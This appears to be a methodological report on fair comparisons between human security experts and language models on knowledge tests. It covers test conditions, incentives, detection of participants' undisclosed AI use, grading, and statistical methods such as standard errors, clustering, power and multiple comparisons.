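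The number of attempts also affects scores. If a four-option question counts as correct when any of three attempts is right, blind guessing scores 58% instead of 25%. A model should therefore get one scored answer per question, as people do. That answer can be a majority vote over several attempts, if the researchers report this and count all the attempts as part of the model's effort.

Repeating the whole test shows how much a model's score varies between runs. Tihanyi and colleagues found that the same model's score could vary by three or four points. Three of their models beat the best human participant by only 1.25 points, so another run could have reversed the result. Researchers should report the average of several runs, not the best one.

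Whether to match the two sides on time, cost or effort depends on the claim:

- **Equal time** suits claims about work with a deadline. In a hacking contest described in The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, the leading AI agents solved challenges about as fast as the ten best human teams.
- **Equal cost** suits an employer deciding what to pay for. An analyst who costs $100 an hour and answers one question a minute costs $1.67 per answer. If a model's short answer costs one cent and a long one 35 cents, the employer could buy four long answers for less than one from the analyst. TasteVal compared one kind of cost, the computing that each side's experiments used.
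- **Each side's best effort** suits a claim about which side knows more. People get as long as they need and a reason to try hard, while the model gets its highest reasoning setting. The report should state the time and money that each side used.

### Fatigue, breaks and question order

Fatigue probably has a smaller effect than a tight time limit. In *Effect of Fatigue and Item Order On Students’ Performance*, Hamamoto Filho, Bremers and colleagues (2026) studied 3,985 Brazilian medical students who took the same 120-question test, one group in order and the other in reverse. The students had four hours and could take breaks when they liked.

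Each group tended to do better on the questions it saw early. The differences in the first half of the test correspond to a gain of one to four percentage points for the group that saw a question early, if half of the other group answered it correctly. The groups' overall scores did not differ, as expected if both tired equally. The researchers did not measure tiredness, and the students may have lost interest instead.

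An effect this small is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap between people and a model, but it can distort comparisons between topics. If the cryptography questions always come last, people will look slightly worse at cryptography than they are. Giving each participant a different random order prevents this. An 80-question test can also offer a break halfway through, with the clock stopped.

Models do not tire, but their earlier answers can influence later ones if all the questions are in one conversation. Starting a new conversation for each question avoids this.

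### Pay, prizes and leaderboards

A study has low stakes for its participants if a poor score costs them nothing. Hamamoto Filho and colleagues cite research showing that effort influences scores particularly on such tests. Careless answers can lower a human baseline considerably. Suppose people would score 76% if they tried on every question, but they guess blindly on 18% of the questions to finish sooner. Their expected score is

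0.82 × 76 + 0.18 × 25 = 66.8%,

which is almost the same drop as the 20-second limit caused in the example above.

Studies differ in what they offer participants. The CyberMetric participants were volunteers, and Tihanyi and colleagues thanked them for completing a long test when it is hard to get people to fill in even a five-minute survey. Van der Vegt and colleagues gave participants a $50 gift card for a two-hour study. AIR promised participants feedback on their performance and a dollar for each correct answer.

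A flat fee attracts participants but rewards them for finishing quickly. Someone paid $60 for a test earns $180 an hour by finishing in 20 minutes and $60 an hour by taking the full hour. Payment per correct answer gives people a reason to be careful, but it may be too small to matter to professionals. At a dollar per answer, raising a score from 67% to 76% on 60 questions earns only $5.40. Private feedback may motivate professionals more. A large prize could increase effort, but it also makes cheating more tempting.

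AI Showdown's leaderboard rewarded speed as well as accuracy, and ranking players by accuracy alone would remove that reason to hurry. Time pressure may also reduce motivation. Gonthier cites an experiment in which people who worked under an explicit deadline found the task less interesting and later chose to spend less time on it.

None of these security studies reports comparing different rewards, so nobody knows how much higher their human baselines would have been with better incentives. A new study could measure this by promising a bonus for accuracy to a random half of its participants.

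Response times can also reveal low effort. If someone answers a 60-word question in two seconds, they almost certainly haven't read it. Researchers can set a minimum plausible time for each question before the study, then report the human baseline with and without the participants who often answered faster than that.

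## Matching instructions, outside help, interface and grading

Even when people and a model answer the same questions with enough time, their test conditions can differ. The model may see solved examples that people don't, people may be able to search the web, and different graders may mark the two sets of answers.

### Instructions and practice examples

In CyberCertBench, Keppler and colleagues showed the models five solved questions from the same field before every question. The examples might contain a useful fact or two, but they mostly teach a model how the test works. It can pick up the answer format the marking software expects, the style of the exam, and the kind of detail that separates the right option from the others. The examples may also show that a question can have several right options, which matters because answers got credit only if they included all the right options and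 none of the wrong ones.

To treat people and models equally, the study would show people the same five solved questions that models get before each part of the test. People could look at these examples again at any time, since a model gets them with every question. They would not find out whether their own answers were right until the end.

Keppler and colleagues tested no people, so the examples put nobody at a disadvantage. But it would be unfair for another team to compare the published model scores with those of people who had no practice.

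Examples can also make a model's score depend more on where the right answer appears. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much models' scores changed when the right answer was option A, B, C or D. For Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, the gap between the best and worst positions grew from 15.3 points without examples to 56.9 with five. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, it grew from 1.6 points to 10.1. One possible reason is that the right answers in the examples were unevenly spread over the four letters.

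Another solution is to give neither side any examples. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) gave models almost the same instructions as people and no solved questions, to measure what the models had learned in training rather than how well they adapted to a prompt. In the models' instructions, a list of the possible answers replaced the final request to answer as quickly as possible.

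Even identical instructions can lead people and models to do different tasks. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) describes a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Some deliberately misleading instructions asked instead whether the two sentences had the same meaning. People followed those instructions and so scored 0 on the intended task, while GPT-4 did the intended task anyway and scored 1, the maximum. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that people can't draw simple inferences.

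Security questions can be ambiguous in a similar way. When asked how soon a company must report a data breach, an engineer may answer under their own country's law and a model under another country's, so the question should name the law. A few unscored practice questions, with explanations of the answers, can show whether the experts and the models have understood the task.

### Closed-book, search and normal tools

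Researchers can allow outside help in three main ways, and each answers a different question.

| Design | What people may use | What the model may use | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book for both | Only their memory | No search or other tools | Who remembers more? |
| Search for both | A search tool | The same search tool | Who is better at finding and using information? |
| Normal tools | Whatever they use at work | Whatever it has when people use it at work | Who gives better answers in practice? |

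A closed-book test is harder to enforce for models than it seems. Tihanyi and colleagues give internet access as one possible reason GPT-4 and GPT-4o knew some recent guidelines. They also point out that GPT-4o can easily do binary arithmetic with a built-in programming tool, while models without one may fail. Researchers should switch off such tools explicitly and keep a log that would show any use of them.

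Access to outside help can change whether people or models score higher. *CodeApex* (Fu, Chai and colleagues, 2023) used multiple-choice questions from university programming exams. People scored 63.4% closed-book and 79.6% open-book. GPT-4, the best model, scored about 69% without books, which placed it between the two human results. The model score is now out of date, but the 16-point difference between the human scores shows how much a baseline can depend on the rules about help.

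People and models can get unequal help even when both are allowed to search. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested both on questions about government services, such as who qualifies for a benefit and when to apply. Five people with any search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.67% on 150 questions. The models could make at most three rounds of searches and open at most ten web pages, and the best of the ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.33% on the same questions.

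The models also decided whether to search. Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on 99.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute 72.1% of model failures to retrieval rather than to gaps in what the models had learned. The human lead is therefore mainly evidence about how well people and models search under these limits.

In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of search questions about Korea, people had the tighter limit. They could use ordinary search engines but not AI assistants, and had 30 minutes per question. In 44 attempts, they ran out of time without finding an answer. GPT-5.5 answered 26 of the same 60 questions correctly.

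Differences in search skill can also reverse a ranking based on memory. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% on a French trivia test and Qwen3.5-9B scored 47%. With the same search tool, Llama rose to 63% and Qwen to 79%. People probably differ in search skill too. An incident responder who knows the name for a suspicious log entry will find information about it much faster than one who doesn't.

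Search tests also partly measure memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that, with search switched off, models could still answer between 20% and 62% of the questions in existing search tests in at least one of four attempts. A study can separate memory from searching by testing experts and models first without search and then with it, on different but equally difficult questions.

The fairest design gives people and models the same closed collection of documents. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), both searched a set of invented articles through the same interface, which returned ten results at a time, and neither could use the real web. The human test covered only 50 questions and was mainly meant to check that the questions could be answered. A security study could fill such a collection with standards, product manuals and the policies of an imaginary company.

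An employer may care more about a comparison in which people use their normal tools. An analyst at work has search engines, internal documents, scripts, colleagues and often a language model. If the analyst uses the same model the study is testing, the result shows how much the analyst adds to the model. Banning AI assistants keeps the two sides separate, but the human score no longer reflects the way many analysts work. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, researchers should report what resources the human participants had and how their test differed from the model's.

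### Participants who secretly use a model

A participant who secretly copies a model's answers usually raises the human baseline. If five of 60 participants copy a model that scores 95%, and the other 55 average 70%, the baseline is 72.1%.

The two CyberMetric participants who admitted using GPT-3.5 gave 23 wrong answers between them (10 and 13). About 21 of these (92%) matched GPT-3.5's answers.

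To see why that is suspicious, suppose that honest people's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. GPT-3.5 got about one question in ten wrong. On a question that a participant misses, the chance that GPT-3.5 also misses it and picks the same one of the three wrong options is

0.10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3%.

Twenty-three mistakes would then produce less than one match on average, and 21 matches would be practically impossible.

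However, people and models make some of the same mistakes, because some questions are hard for both and one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Suppose GPT-3.5 also misses half of the questions that honest people miss, and picks the same wrong option 70% of the time when it does. The chance of a match would then be 35%, and 23 mistakes would produce about eight matches. Twenty-one matches would still be extremely unlikely, so the evidence against these two participants was strong even before they confessed.

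The case would be much weaker against someone who made few mistakes. CyberMetric's best legitimate participant made nine. If each mistake has a 35% chance of matching the model's answer, about one in six honest people with nine mistakes would match the model on at least five, compared with about one in 200,000 if the chance is 3.3%.

The number of matches also depends on which model runs are used for comparison. In the run that Tihanyi and colleagues list, GPT-3.5 got eight questions wrong. Each participant could have matched at most eight of those mistakes, or 16 between them, so some of the 21 matches must come from other runs. Comparing people's answers with several runs makes copying easier to detect, but it also produces more accidental matches for people who didn't copy.

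Comparing a participant's wrong answers with those of language models may not reveal which model the participant used. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that each model has its own pattern of mistakes, but that these patterns are correlated. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), accurate models are especially likely to share wrong answers, perhaps partly because some wrong options are nearly right. Human experts may choose those options too.

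*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) points out that correct answers don't help detect AI use, since a well-prepared person and a model will both give them. It proposes slightly altering the pictures in exam questions so that an AI assistant tends to choose a particular wrong option. This can expose people who copy throughout a test, but not those who consult a model on a few questions. Without such alterations, matching participants' mistakes to a model's hardly works on easy tests any more. Leading models now miss at most two of the 80 CyberMetric questions, which leaves almost no mistakes to compare.

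### How common undisclosed use is

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured undisclosed use directly, from chat histories donated by 408 weekly ChatGPT users who took part in paid studies on Prolific. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, although 68% of the participants had used it for a study at least once. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't check. The true rate may be higher, since the researchers couldn't see participants' use of other AI services.

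Other estimates are much higher. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a summer 2024 survey in which about a third of Prolific participants said they used models for open-ended questions. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in 2025 and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They relied on records of copying and pasting and on participants' own reports.

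These rates aren't directly comparable, because some count people and others count submissions. People may also be more tempted to use outside help on a knowledge test than on an opinion survey, especially if the test pays for correct answers. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance in studies that paid more or took longer.

Asking people whether they used a model doesn't reliably identify those who did. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted it, including those they had flagged. Asking people beforehand not to use AI may help. With that request, the number of flagged participants fell from four of 50 to none of 50, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

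Supervision is the strongest protection against outside help. An invigilator in the room, or on a video call that shows the participant's desk as well as their face, can notice a second device. But supervised sessions are hard to schedule for busy professionals, and some will refuse them.

Screen recording can show a participant using a chatbot in another window but not on a phone. Security professionals may also object to having their screens recorded on computers that hold confidential information, so the researchers may need to supply the computers. Logging activity only on the test page is less intrusive but also less reliable. Xu and Malkin found that using frequent tab switching to detect chatbot use produced many false alarms and missed many suspected users. Records of pasting are even less informative on a multiple-choice test, because participants don't need to paste their answers.

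Researchers can do answer matching after the test, without participants' cooperation. A match is best treated as a reason to investigate a participant further, not as proof of cheating. A good compromise is to supervise a randomly chosen third of the participants and compare their scores with the others'. The supervised group also shows how often honest participants' mistakes match the model's.

### Layout, language and option order

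In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the presentation of a test can change a human baseline. Their participants answered 960 questions about images. They saw each image for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the image or both before and after it. People scored 66.9% under the hardest conditions and 81% under the easiest. Thirteen of 20 models beat the lower score, but only six beat the higher one.

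Layout probably matters less in a security quiz, which has no time limit as strict as an 80-millisecond glimpse. But reading the question first raised scores by 5.2 points even when people could look at the image for as long as they liked. Security tests sometimes ask people to read a long record of a software flaw and then judge a statement about it. A model receives the whole text at once, so people should see the record and the statement together.

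Screen size may matter less than whether everything fits on the screen. In the image study, people's scores varied by only 2.7 points between images 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide. But four long commands may not fit on a phone, and someone who has to scroll between them may miss a crucial character. Researchers can require a desktop computer or at least record which device each person used.

Showing all the questions at once lets people use one question to answer another. For example, a question about which port the remote login program SSH uses is easy if a later question mentions "SSH traffic on port 22". A participant who can go back can correct their answer, while a model that sees each question in a new conversation can't. The simplest solution is to show people one question at a time and not let them go back. If going back is part of the test, the model should also see all the questions together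 and be able to revise its answers.

A model normally answers every question, while a person may leave some blank, which usually lowers the person's score. Someone who skips eight of 80 four-option questions loses the two correct answers that random guessing would earn on average, or 2.5 percentage points. Researchers should either require an answer to every question or give people and models the same option to say "don't know".

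The language of the test can affect both human and model scores. GPT-4o scored 92.9% on the Chinese multiple-choice questions in SecBench and 83.2% on the English ones. However, Jing and colleagues used different questions in the two languages, so the English ones may have been harder. To isolate the effect of language, researchers need to translate the same questions and have the translations checked by specialists who work in the target language. People should take the test in the language they use at work, and the model should get the same version.

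The order of the answer options also affects models' scores. Li and colleagues ran the MMLU test four times for each model, put every right answer in the same position within a run, and changed that position between runs. GPT-5.2's scores for its best and worst positions differed by 2.2 to 8.1 points, depending on the prompt. The gap was 20.8 points on questions translated into Chinese, compared with 3.6 in English with the same type of prompt. DeepSeek's models showed almost no effect when they reasoned at length before answering.

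Most of this effect disappears if A, B, C and D are each right equally often. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models tended to avoid option D, but a single run with a roughly balanced answer key gave almost the same score as the average of all four positions. Tihanyi and colleagues also spread CyberMetric's right answers evenly. People may also have habits, such as choosing the first option that looks reasonable, so each participant should get a different random order. Options such as "all of the above" have to stay last.

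### "Don't know" answers and penalties

Most tests score a wrong answer no lower than a blank, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. At work, though, an analyst who says "I don't know, let me check" does less harm than one who confidently gives the wrong command.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if they were confident. They scored each model with the formula

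index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *a* questions the model declined to answer. The index runs from −100 to 100. In the following invented example, an analyst and a model each face 60 questions.

| | Correct | Incorrect | "Don't know" | Accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
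| Analyst | 40 | 5 | 15 | 66.7% | 58.3 |
| Model | 46 | 14 | 0 | 76.7% | 53.3 |

The model scores higher on accuracy, but the analyst scores higher on the index. Jackson and colleagues found a similar reversal between models in November 2025. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, got 39% of the questions right but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, so its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the best index, 4.8, because it declined to answer more often.

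Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. A blind guess among four options loses half a point on average, while someone who can rule out two options breaks even. If the penalty for a wrong answer is only a third of a point, a blind guess breaks even. The instructions for both the experts and the models need to state the penalty up front, because it should affect when they answer.

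Scores that penalise wrong answers also reflect attitudes to risk. A cautious analyst who is 60% sure may choose "don't know" and so score lower than a bolder colleague with the same knowledge. Researchers can get around this by making everyone choose an answer and then mark whether they would rather have said "don't know". The researchers can then calculate both accuracy and the index from the same test.

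### Grading open-ended answers

In CTFKnow, GPT-4 Turbo graded the models' open-ended answers, while people graded those of the five undergraduates. Ji and colleagues used human graders for the students because they feared that a model would be biased against the students' answers, which tended to be brief. The precaution was reasonable, but the human and model graders may not have been equally strict.

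The students got 49 of their 150 open-ended answers right. They would have needed 76 to match GPT-4o's 50.7%, so grading errors could account for the whole gap only if the human graders had wrongly rejected 27 correct answers. That seems unlikely, but stricter or more lenient grading could have changed the gap by several points.

Changing the grader can change a score. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.26% when Alibaba's Qwen2.5 graded its answers and 51.90% when it graded them itself. Ji and colleagues took the similar results as a sign that the grading was unbiased. The results do suggest that GPT-4 Turbo didn't favour itself, but they don't show how either model would have graded a student's short answer. In SecBench, GPT-4o mini also graded the short answers of 16 models, including its own.

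*The Synthetic Web* used the same grader for people and models, which is fairer than using different graders, but a shared grader can still misgrade one side more often. Suppose people and a model both get 60% of the questions right, but the grader rejects 12% of the people's correct answers for being too short. Their score falls to 52.8%. If the grader makes no such mistakes with the model's longer answers, the model leads by about seven points.

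A shared rubric can prevent some of these errors by setting out what an answer must achieve rather than how it must look. In the question about finding files whose names begin with "f", the reference answer has four steps, but a student might write only `ls f*`. In an ordinary Linux shell, that command succeeds if such a file exists and fails if none does, so it also solves the problem. A grader looking for the four steps could easily mark it wrong. The rubric should therefore list known alternatives and specify whether small typing errors count.

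In blind grading, the graders don't know whether an answer came from a person or a model. Researchers remove the labels and mix the answers, but length and style can still reveal the source. In Xu and Malkin's survey, responses they attributed to models had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others. Giving people and models the same limit, such as "one command or at most 20 words", makes the source harder to guess. It also keeps a model from covering several possible answers in one long reply.

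At least two people who know the subject should independently grade a sample of answers from each side. Researchers can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two graders agree on 90% of the answers and each marks half of them correct, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If they still agree on 90% but each marks 90% correct, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.44.

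A model can grade the remaining answers if it agrees well with the human graders. Jackson and colleagues compared four models with human grading and chose the one that agreed best. When a study compares models with people, researchers also need to check agreement separately for model answers and human answers. A grader that is reliable on a thousand model answers may still misgrade brief human ones, and an overall agreement figure would hide those errors.

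### Controls for each condition

| Condition | Difference it creates | Side it favours | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | One side learns the format and style of the test | Usually the model | The same examples for both, or none |
| Ambiguous instructions | The two sides do different tasks | Either | Precise wording and unscored practice questions |
| Search and other tools | One side can look up or calculate answers | The side with more help | The same tools for both, or none, with a log of their use |
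| Secret use of a model | The human score includes a model's answers | People | Supervision of at least a random part of the group |
| Small screen or split text | People miss information | The model | A desktop computer, with all the text for a question visible together |
| Seeing all questions and going back | One question can reveal the answer to another | People, if the model sees one question at a time | The same access to earlier and later questions |
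| Skipping | Blanks earn less than guesses | The model | A required answer, or a "don't know" option for both |
| Language | One side understands the questions less well | Either | Checked translations in people's working language, with the same version for the model |
| Option order | Some positions attract more answers | Either | A balanced answer key and random order for each participant |
| Penalty for wrong answers | Caution and self-knowledge affect the score | The side that better judges when it is right | The same announced rule, with accuracy reported as well |
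| Grading of open-ended answers | Graders treat length or style differently | Usually the model | A length limit, blind grading, a shared rubric and a check of agreement for each side |

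## Calculating sample size, uncertainty and the gap

A human baseline of 75% would have been different with other participants or questions, because both are samples. CyberMetric's 19 experienced participants stand in for all experienced security professionals, and its 80 questions stand in for everything the researchers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language model test as draws from a much larger imaginary pool, since researchers want to know about the skill behind the answers. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* similarly says that psychologists who study reasoning should treat their logic puzzles as a sample, because they usually want conclusions about all puzzles of that kind.

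The standard error is the typical size of the error from chance in sampling. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for this kind of error, so it doesn't get wider if the participants were in a hurry, the best experts didn't take part or the answer key was wrong.

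### People and questions together

If *p* people all answer the same *k* questions, the standard error (SE) of their average score follows from

SE² = *σ*²(person)/*p* + *σ*²(question)/*k* + *σ*²(residual)/(*pk*).

The person variance measures how much people differ in knowledge, and the question variance measures how much questions differ in difficulty. The residual is the variance from everything else, such as lucky guesses or a topic that one person happened to read about recently. This split comes from generalizability theory, a branch of test statistics.

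Suppose people's true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the questions' difficulties have one of 0.20, and the average score is 75%. The total variance of a right-or-wrong answer is then 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Subtracting the person variance (0.01) and the question variance (0.04) leaves a residual of 0.1375. For 19 people and 80 questions,

SE² = 0.01/19 + 0.04/80 + 0.1375/1,520 = 0.00112,

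so the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points.

| People | Questions | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 80 | 1,520 | 3.3 points |
| 60 | 80 | 4,800 | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 80 | 80,000 | 2.3 points |
| 19 | 320 | 6,080 | 2.6 points |
| 60 | 320 | 19,200 | 1.7 points |

Quadrupling the number of questions reduces the standard error about as much as tripling the number of people. With the same 80 questions, the standard error can't fall below 2.2 points however many people take part, so recruiting 1,000 is mostly a waste.

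Few professionals will answer all 320 questions, so each of the 19 participants could answer a different random 80. The standard error would then be about 2.7 points, almost as low as if everyone had answered all 320.

### The interval for CyberMetric

The scores that Tihanyi and colleagues list for their 19 experienced participants average 75.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 19 gives a standard error of 2.4 points. For a sample this small, the 95% interval extends 2.1 standard errors on each side of the mean instead of 1.96. That is about 5 points each way, so the interval runs from roughly 70% to 80%.

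This interval accounts for chance in who took part, but not in which 80 questions were chosen. Another 80 could have been easier or harder. Tihanyi and colleagues don't report how many people answered each question correctly, so we don't know how much difficulty actually varied between questions. If we include this variation, using the standard deviation of 0.20 assumed above, the margin grows from about 5 points to 6.5.

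Smaller groups have much wider margins of error. In SECURE, the seven doctoral students scored five points higher than the seven professionals. Under the same assumptions, the margin around that gap is more than 11 points, even though both groups answered the same questions and differences between questions therefore largely cancel out. The *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard warns that small samples make noisy baselines and recommends setting the number of participants with a power calculation, which works out how many a study needs to detect a gap of a given size.

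### Variation between runs

A model's score also varies from run to run. In CyberMetric, it varied by three or four percentage points, or about three of the 80 questions. Tihanyi and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that makes a model's word choice partly random.

Averaging several runs reduces this variation but not the variation between questions. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

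Lowering the temperature makes runs more alike, but Miller advises against it unless researchers want to study the model at that setting. A model that picks the right answer 60% of the time may pick it every time at temperature zero, and one that picks it 40% of the time may never pick it. The score then barely changes between runs, but it depends more on which questions the test includes.

Running the same model repeatedly also doesn't replace testing more models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that repeating a question to the same model may reduce noise but doesn't create another independent test-taker. Twenty runs of GPT-4o are like one person taking the test twenty times, so they support a claim only about GPT-4o with that prompt. For a broader claim, researchers also have to vary the prompts and models.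 *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to estimate the variation from prompts, models and runs in a pilot, then calculate how many of each the study needs.

### Law and open-source tools in AI Showdown

The 2,439 answers in AI Showdown sound like a lot, but they come to about 116 per topic, 8.7 per player and 3.9 per question. RSAC contrasts the players' 19% failure rate in law, their best topic, with the models' 17% in open-source tools, their worst. If law had 116 answers and each was independent of the others, the standard error of the players' failure rate would be

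√(0.19 × 0.81 / 116) = 0.036.

The margin is therefore about 7 points, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 26%. The two-point difference from the models' 17% could easily be due to chance. Players picked their own topics, so law may have had many more or fewer answers than average. With only 50 answers, the margin would be 11 points.

The models' 17% is uncertain too, since each topic had only about 30 questions.

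The contrast also sets the players' best of 21 topics against the models' worst. Even if the players' true failure rate had been 33% on every topic, the lowest observed rate among the 21 would have been about 25% by chance. Chance therefore probably explains some of the players' success in law and some of the models' trouble with open-source tools, and it probably made the two sides look closer than they were. But the comparison is of little use anyway, because the players' failure rate in law and the models' failure rate in open-source tools don't show who knows more about either topic.

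### Clustering

Answers from the same player are not independent. A privacy lawyer who gets one law question right will probably get the next one right as well, so nine answers from one lawyer provide less information than nine answers from nine people. If each player contributes *m* answers, the margin has to be multiplied by

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between two answers from the same player. In the worked example above, *ρ* is about 0.05 across all topics. It is probably higher within a single topic, where specialists and outsiders differ more.

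| Law answers per player | Players behind the 116 answers | Margin if *ρ* = 0.1 | Margin if *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 4 | 29 | 8.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 9 | 13 | 9.6 points | 11.5 points |

RSAC's post doesn't say how many players answered law questions, so the true margin could be anywhere in this range or beyond it.

The players' overall failure rate of nearly 33% is much more certain. Allowing for differences between players and between questions, with the same standard deviations as before, widens its margin of error from 1.9 points to about 2.6. Most of the models failed far less often than the players, but a model with a failure rate of 31% or 35% would be too close to them to tell reliably which did better.

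Questions also come in clusters. GPT-3.5 wrote ten CyberMetric questions from each chunk of text, so someone who knows the source text has an advantage on all ten. Miller measured the effect of clustering on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when the calculation accounted for shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical tests of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

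### Comparing question by question

Comparing two averages loses information if people and the model answered the same questions. A better method subtracts the share of people who got each question right from the model's score on it, then averages the differences. A question that the model and 60% of people get right gives a difference of +40 points, and one that the model gets wrong but 90% of people get right gives −90.

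This helps because a test with unusually hard questions tends to lower both scores, which leaves the gap between them roughly the same. The variance of the difference on a single question is

*D*² = *σ*²(model) + *σ*²(question) − 2*r* *σ*(model) *σ*(question),

where *σ*²(model) is the variance of the model's right and wrong answers, and *r* is the correlation between the model's answers and how easy people find the questions. Replacing the question variance with *D*² in the formula for people's average gives the standard error of the gap.

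In Miller's example of two models with a correlation of 0.5, pairing the questions cuts the variance by half. The paper's figure of a third is an arithmetic error. Pairing helps less when comparing people with models, because they agree less about which questions are hard than two models do. It is still worth doing because it takes no extra work.

CyberMetric shows how much the margin depends on what counts as a sample. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 81.25%, 5.9 points above the experienced participants. The calculation below assumes that *r* is 0.3 and that a model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs.

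| What could have been different | Margin around the 5.9-point gap |
|---|---|
| The people | 5 points |
| The people and the model's run | 6 points |
| The people, the run and the questions | 10 points |

The model's lead is clear only if we treat its run and the 80 questions as fixed. The same applies to the other four models that scored between 78.75% and 82.5%, so CyberMetric can't establish whether any of the five has more cybersecurity knowledge than experienced professionals. The six models that scored at least 90% lead by 15 points or more, with margins of error of 7 or 8 points, so chance can't explain their leads.

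A mixed-effects model does the same job when the data are less tidy, for example when people answered different numbers of questions. It estimates the effects of people and questions together:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *μ* + *γM* + *u*(person) + *v*(question) + *w*(question)*M*.

Here *P* is the chance of a correct answer, *M* is 1 for the language model and 0 for a person, and *γ* is the gap. The term *u* accounts for differences in ability between people, *v* for differences in difficulty between questions, and *w* for questions that are unusually easy or hard for the language model. Leaving out *w* usually makes the result look more certain than it is.

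Researchers who prefer something simpler can use a bootstrap. They randomly draw 19 people from the 19 participants, allowing repeats, and 80 questions from the 80 in the same way. They must keep all the answers to each question together, including those from the model's repeated runs. They then calculate the gap and repeat the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps gives the 95% confidence interval. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) handles paired questions, clusters and bootstraps for comparisons between models.

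### How many people and questions a study needs

Power is the chance that a study detects a real gap of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommended calculating power before comparing a system with a baseline, and warned that an underpowered experiment is not convincing evidence of progress. With the usual 80% power and 5% risk of a false positive, the smallest gap a study can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors.

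The table assumes that people average 75%, the model scores about 85%, *r* is 0.3, and everyone answers every question once.

| People | Questions | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 80 | 4.7 points | 13 points |
| 60 | 80 | 4.2 points | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 80 | 4.0 points | 11 points |
| 19 | 320 | 3.1 points | 9 points |
| 60 | 320 | 2.4 points | 7 points |

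Questions matter even more for the gap than for the human average, because the model adds its own variation from question to question. A team that has recruited 19 people would usually do better to write more questions than to look for more people. With the figures from Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 730 questions. (The paper gives 970 because of the same slip.)

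These figures depend on guesses about the variances, which a pilot can replace with estimates. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) point out in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that most power formulas don't cover studies in which a sample of people responds to a sample of materials. For reaction-time experiments, they recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. That number doesn't transfer directly to a quiz scored right or wrong, but researchers can still use the paper's method. They can delete people or questions from an existing data set, or simulate new ones, and see how often the analysis still finds the gap.

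### Many topics and many models

AI Showdown allows 21 × 39 = 819 comparisons between the players and a single model on a single topic. If there were no real differences, about 41 of these would still be statistically significant at the 5% level. A researcher who searched through all the comparisons could report any of those 41 as a striking finding.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 21 topics, each result then needs a *p*-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real one) below 0.24%. The margin for law grows from 7 points to 11. Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5%/21, the next smallest with 5%/20, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

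A consistent pattern across topics can be convincing even if few of the individual results are. The models beat the players on all 21 topics. If each topic had been a coin toss, the models would have had about a one in two million chance of winning them all. The topics aren't fully independent, because the same models and some of the same players took part in several, but luck is still a very poor explanation for the overall result.

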